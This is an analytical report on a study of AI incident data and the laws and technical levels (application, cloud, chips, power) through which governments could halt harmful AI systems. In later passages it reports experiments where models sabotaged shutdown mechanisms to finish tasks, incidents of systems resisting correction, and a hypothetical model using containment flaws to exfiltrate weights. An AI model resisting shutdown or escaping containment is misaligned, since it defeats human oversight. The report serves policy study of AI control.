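Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving deployed AI. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anybody could have stopped it. Perez dropped the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left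 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count, as when a Silicon Valley shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a small child in 2016.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. The other 32 came from an automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing in the data to a kill switch. Agencies and courts together stopped the system in about 8% of all incidents. One of their stops was the grounding of the 737 MAX, so Perez's definition of AI is broad.

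Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible in principle. Of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it in 340. In the other 632, nobody could have done so at the time. He calls the gap legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make somebody else use them, and technical if somebody would first have had to build the means.

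| Incidents in which something was missing | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| **By harm:** economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By system:** ordinary tool | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent that acts largely on its own | 5 | 30 | 14% |

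The large legal gap has little bearing on emergency law because it consists mostly of deepfakes, fraud, biased risk scores and similar harms, which would almost never count as an emergency under any of the statutes. The figures for physical harms and agents are more relevant, and they seem to support the view that the real problem is technical.

The technical gaps do not show, however, that officials would have no way to turn an AI system off. In one of them, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky. The missing technology was a way to detect the hazard in time. A halt order needs a way to turn a system off within hours, which is much simpler. Vehicles and robots also account for 23 of the 30 technical gaps among agents. Only six involve software agents like the one in the deployment case, too few to support a conclusion.

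### How reliable the figures are

The two models' codings of what stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their codings of whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. The 60% corresponds to 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models' codings had matched, and changed the coding in five.

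He fixed the coding rules before the models started, but set the rules for resolving disagreements after the models had finished and he had looked at disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. This leaves some room for bias, although he resolved the remaining close calls against his own argument. Resolving them the other way would raise the share of incidents with no stop from 80% to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share is 83%. The finding that people rarely stop harmful AI therefore holds up well, at least for incidents that reach the database.

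The 80% legal share is much less secure, because it depends heavily on one rule. The models were instructed to count harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. When Perez recoded the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell to 68%. But the models had also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would be about 41%. That recoding would be extreme, because a platform can usually remove a deepfake once somebody reports it.

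The breakdown by harm and type of system depends less on that rule, because few deepfakes cause physical harm. But Perez had not planned the breakdown in advance, and the models were least consistent at judging how autonomous a system was.

It is also unclear how much past incidents reveal about a catastrophe. If a company quietly stops a dangerous system in time, the incident may never appear in the database. Agents account for about a tenth of the incidents, and a system resisted being stopped in only two. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The database covers deployed systems, so a system still in training could hardly appear in it.

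### Seven binding laws out of forty

The seven binding laws in Perez's survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies differ widely in what they require.

| Law | What it provides | Main weakness for a halt order |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk systems must have a stop function, and businesses must suspend their use of one that presents a risk; the European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market | No public authority can use the stop function |
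| South Korea's informatisation Act | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good cause | No agency is in the lead |
| South Korea's AI Act (in force 2026) | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties | Requires an investigation first |
| Vietnam's AI law (2025) | State agencies can suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | Mostly requires an incident first |
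| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators can suspend a public service | Does not cover unreleased models |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that faces a major security threat, and regulators can order a stop | Covers one kind of service |
| California's AI Transparency Act (2024) | A developer must cancel a licence within 96 hours if the licensee disables the labelling of AI content | Has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities |

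The Korean informatisation Act comes closest to a general power to order a halt. A risk can trigger it, the decision does not depend on the company's own assessment, and it applies to developers as well as service providers. A Korean official might therefore try to use it in the training case.

None of the seven lets officials order a stop at the level of servers, chips or electricity. None coordinates a stop at several places at once, requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped, or specifies who may allow it to restart. Only the 2026 Chinese measures require a company to keep records when it stops a service. The only sequence the EU Act sets is the order in which companies and authorities must notify one another.

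The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how often AI law provides for a halt. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the figure seven out of 28. Others are voluntary standards or company policies, which could not have imposed a binding duty. Perez also left out general emergency statutes and export controls, although an export-control letter took two Anthropic models offline in June. His survey is good evidence that AI law rarely provides for a halt, but it does not show that governments have no other way to order one.

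### What an official can switch off

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divide shutdowns into levels, from chips and buildings up to the software through which an AI system acts. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. The table combines these levels with Perez's account of who controls each one and what keeps running after a stop there.

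| Level | Narrow stop | Blunt stop | Who controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Block one agent's passwords and digital keys | Suspend a whole company's account | The business using the agent | The agent may retry or find another tool |
| Cloud | Shut down the program that runs one agent | Close the customer's account | The business or its cloud provider | Somebody can restart the program elsewhere |
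| Model | Block one user | Withdraw the model | The developer, or whoever hosts the copy | Instructions already sent, and other copies |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect a whole building | Network operators | Everything inside the building |
| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect them all | The data centre's operator | Stored weights, and chips elsewhere |
| Electricity | Cut power to one set of machines | Cut power to the building | The operator or the utility | Machines on backup power |

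The application level is a useful place to intervene because a model only produces output. A separate program turns that output into actions, such as logging in to a hospital's computer. Perez points out that this program is ordinary software. If somebody revokes its password, it cannot log in, whatever the model produces. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a product that works this way. It can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

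Controls like these must work without the agent's cooperation. In one experiment that Perez describes, with 13 models and over 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions. These situations were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a test based on realistic, harmless ones. An agent can also obey too easily. One shut itself down and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Companies would also need a safeguard against impostors under British emergency regulations, because these can let officials give orders by telephone.

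A more ambitious idea is to build the control into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. A regulator could then stop a training run by declining to renew the licence, even if the developer and the cloud provider refused to help. Licensed chips might also give a government some control over a data centre abroad, which no domestic halt order can provide. But this is still a proposal, and it would not affect ordinary chips already in use.

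### What a shutdown leaves behind

Copies of the weights are the hardest problem. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent, but had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Perez notes that an outsider cannot easily confirm deletion, because a company can copy weights quickly and train them further until the new model is hard to recognise. A rule against copying weights would be just as hard to check.

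A shutdown also does not reverse what an agent has already done, such as sending emails, making payments, altering records or disabling a water plant.

### How much a perfect statute would change

Suppose a government had a statute that let a minister sign an order within minutes on evidence of risk alone. The order would bind every company in the country, and no court would suspend it.

In the training case, this statute would solve most of the problem. All the weights are in one data centre, and the cloud provider that owns the chips can stop the run, so the missing element is almost entirely legal. That would be true even if the developer owned the chips, because officials could enter the building and switch them off.

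The remaining difficulty is that the model may have used flaws it found in its containment software to get something out before the order arrived. Officials would need the data centre's logs to find out. They should have the provider disconnect the building from outside networks first, then stop the run and lock the storage. Perez warns that cutting the electricity first could destroy or corrupt the logs.

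**The deployment case.** A perfect statute would achieve much less here. The cloud provider could stop its copy quickly. The colocation company could disconnect the licensee's machines without affecting other tenants, but only once officials had found the right building. Colgan and colleagues list failure to locate the agent as one way an order to cut its power could fail, and they criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides instead of how to carry out the decision. The foreign copy would keep running, and if it was driving most of the attack, stopping both domestic copies might do little to protect the next group of hospitals.

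Officials might protect those hospitals faster by having them cancel stolen passwords and disconnect vulnerable systems. This works wherever the model is running. It depends mostly on skilled staff and a list of whom to call, and much less on legal power over AI companies.

Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", according to a review that Perez quotes. A perfect statute would have provided the power to compel cooperation, but only within one country.

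Legal power and technical ability are also less separate than the two test cases suggest, because a law can require companies to build the ability in advance. Perez proposes that every company controlling one of these levels be required to maintain a way to stop the system there, under a plan agreed before deployment. He would also require hospitals and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI. Amendment NC12's duty to install shutdown equipment is a narrower version of this idea. In the deployment case, two years of such preparation would probably help more than a perfect legal power to give orders during the emergency.

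### Who may order a shutdown, of what, and when

Klaassen and Frazier's criticism that kill-switch proposals leave the holder, target and justification of the power unclear applies only partly to general emergency law.

The argument that legal power is missing is weakest on the question of who holds it, because emergency statutes usually name a president, a governor or senior ministers. Several British ministers could sign the same regulations, and two Chinese agencies might both claim the lead, but a government can settle these coordination problems in advance. Some of the new proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, are also clear about who holds the power.

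The criticism about what to shut off applies at least as strongly to emergency law. A statute written for floods doesn't specify whether an official should block an account, withdraw a model or close a building. One advantage of this vagueness is that British emergency regulations could cover any of these levels. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, is directed at the company behind the model and, as Perez notes, includes no measure for servers, chips or electricity.

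Deciding when a shutdown is justified is difficult for both. Emergency statutes contain legal standards for this, and judges have applied some of them, but no court has decided whether alarming test results from an AI model can meet one. A new law could settle that directly. The AI Kill Switch Act does so by excluding what happens in structured testing, which leaves the training case uncovered.
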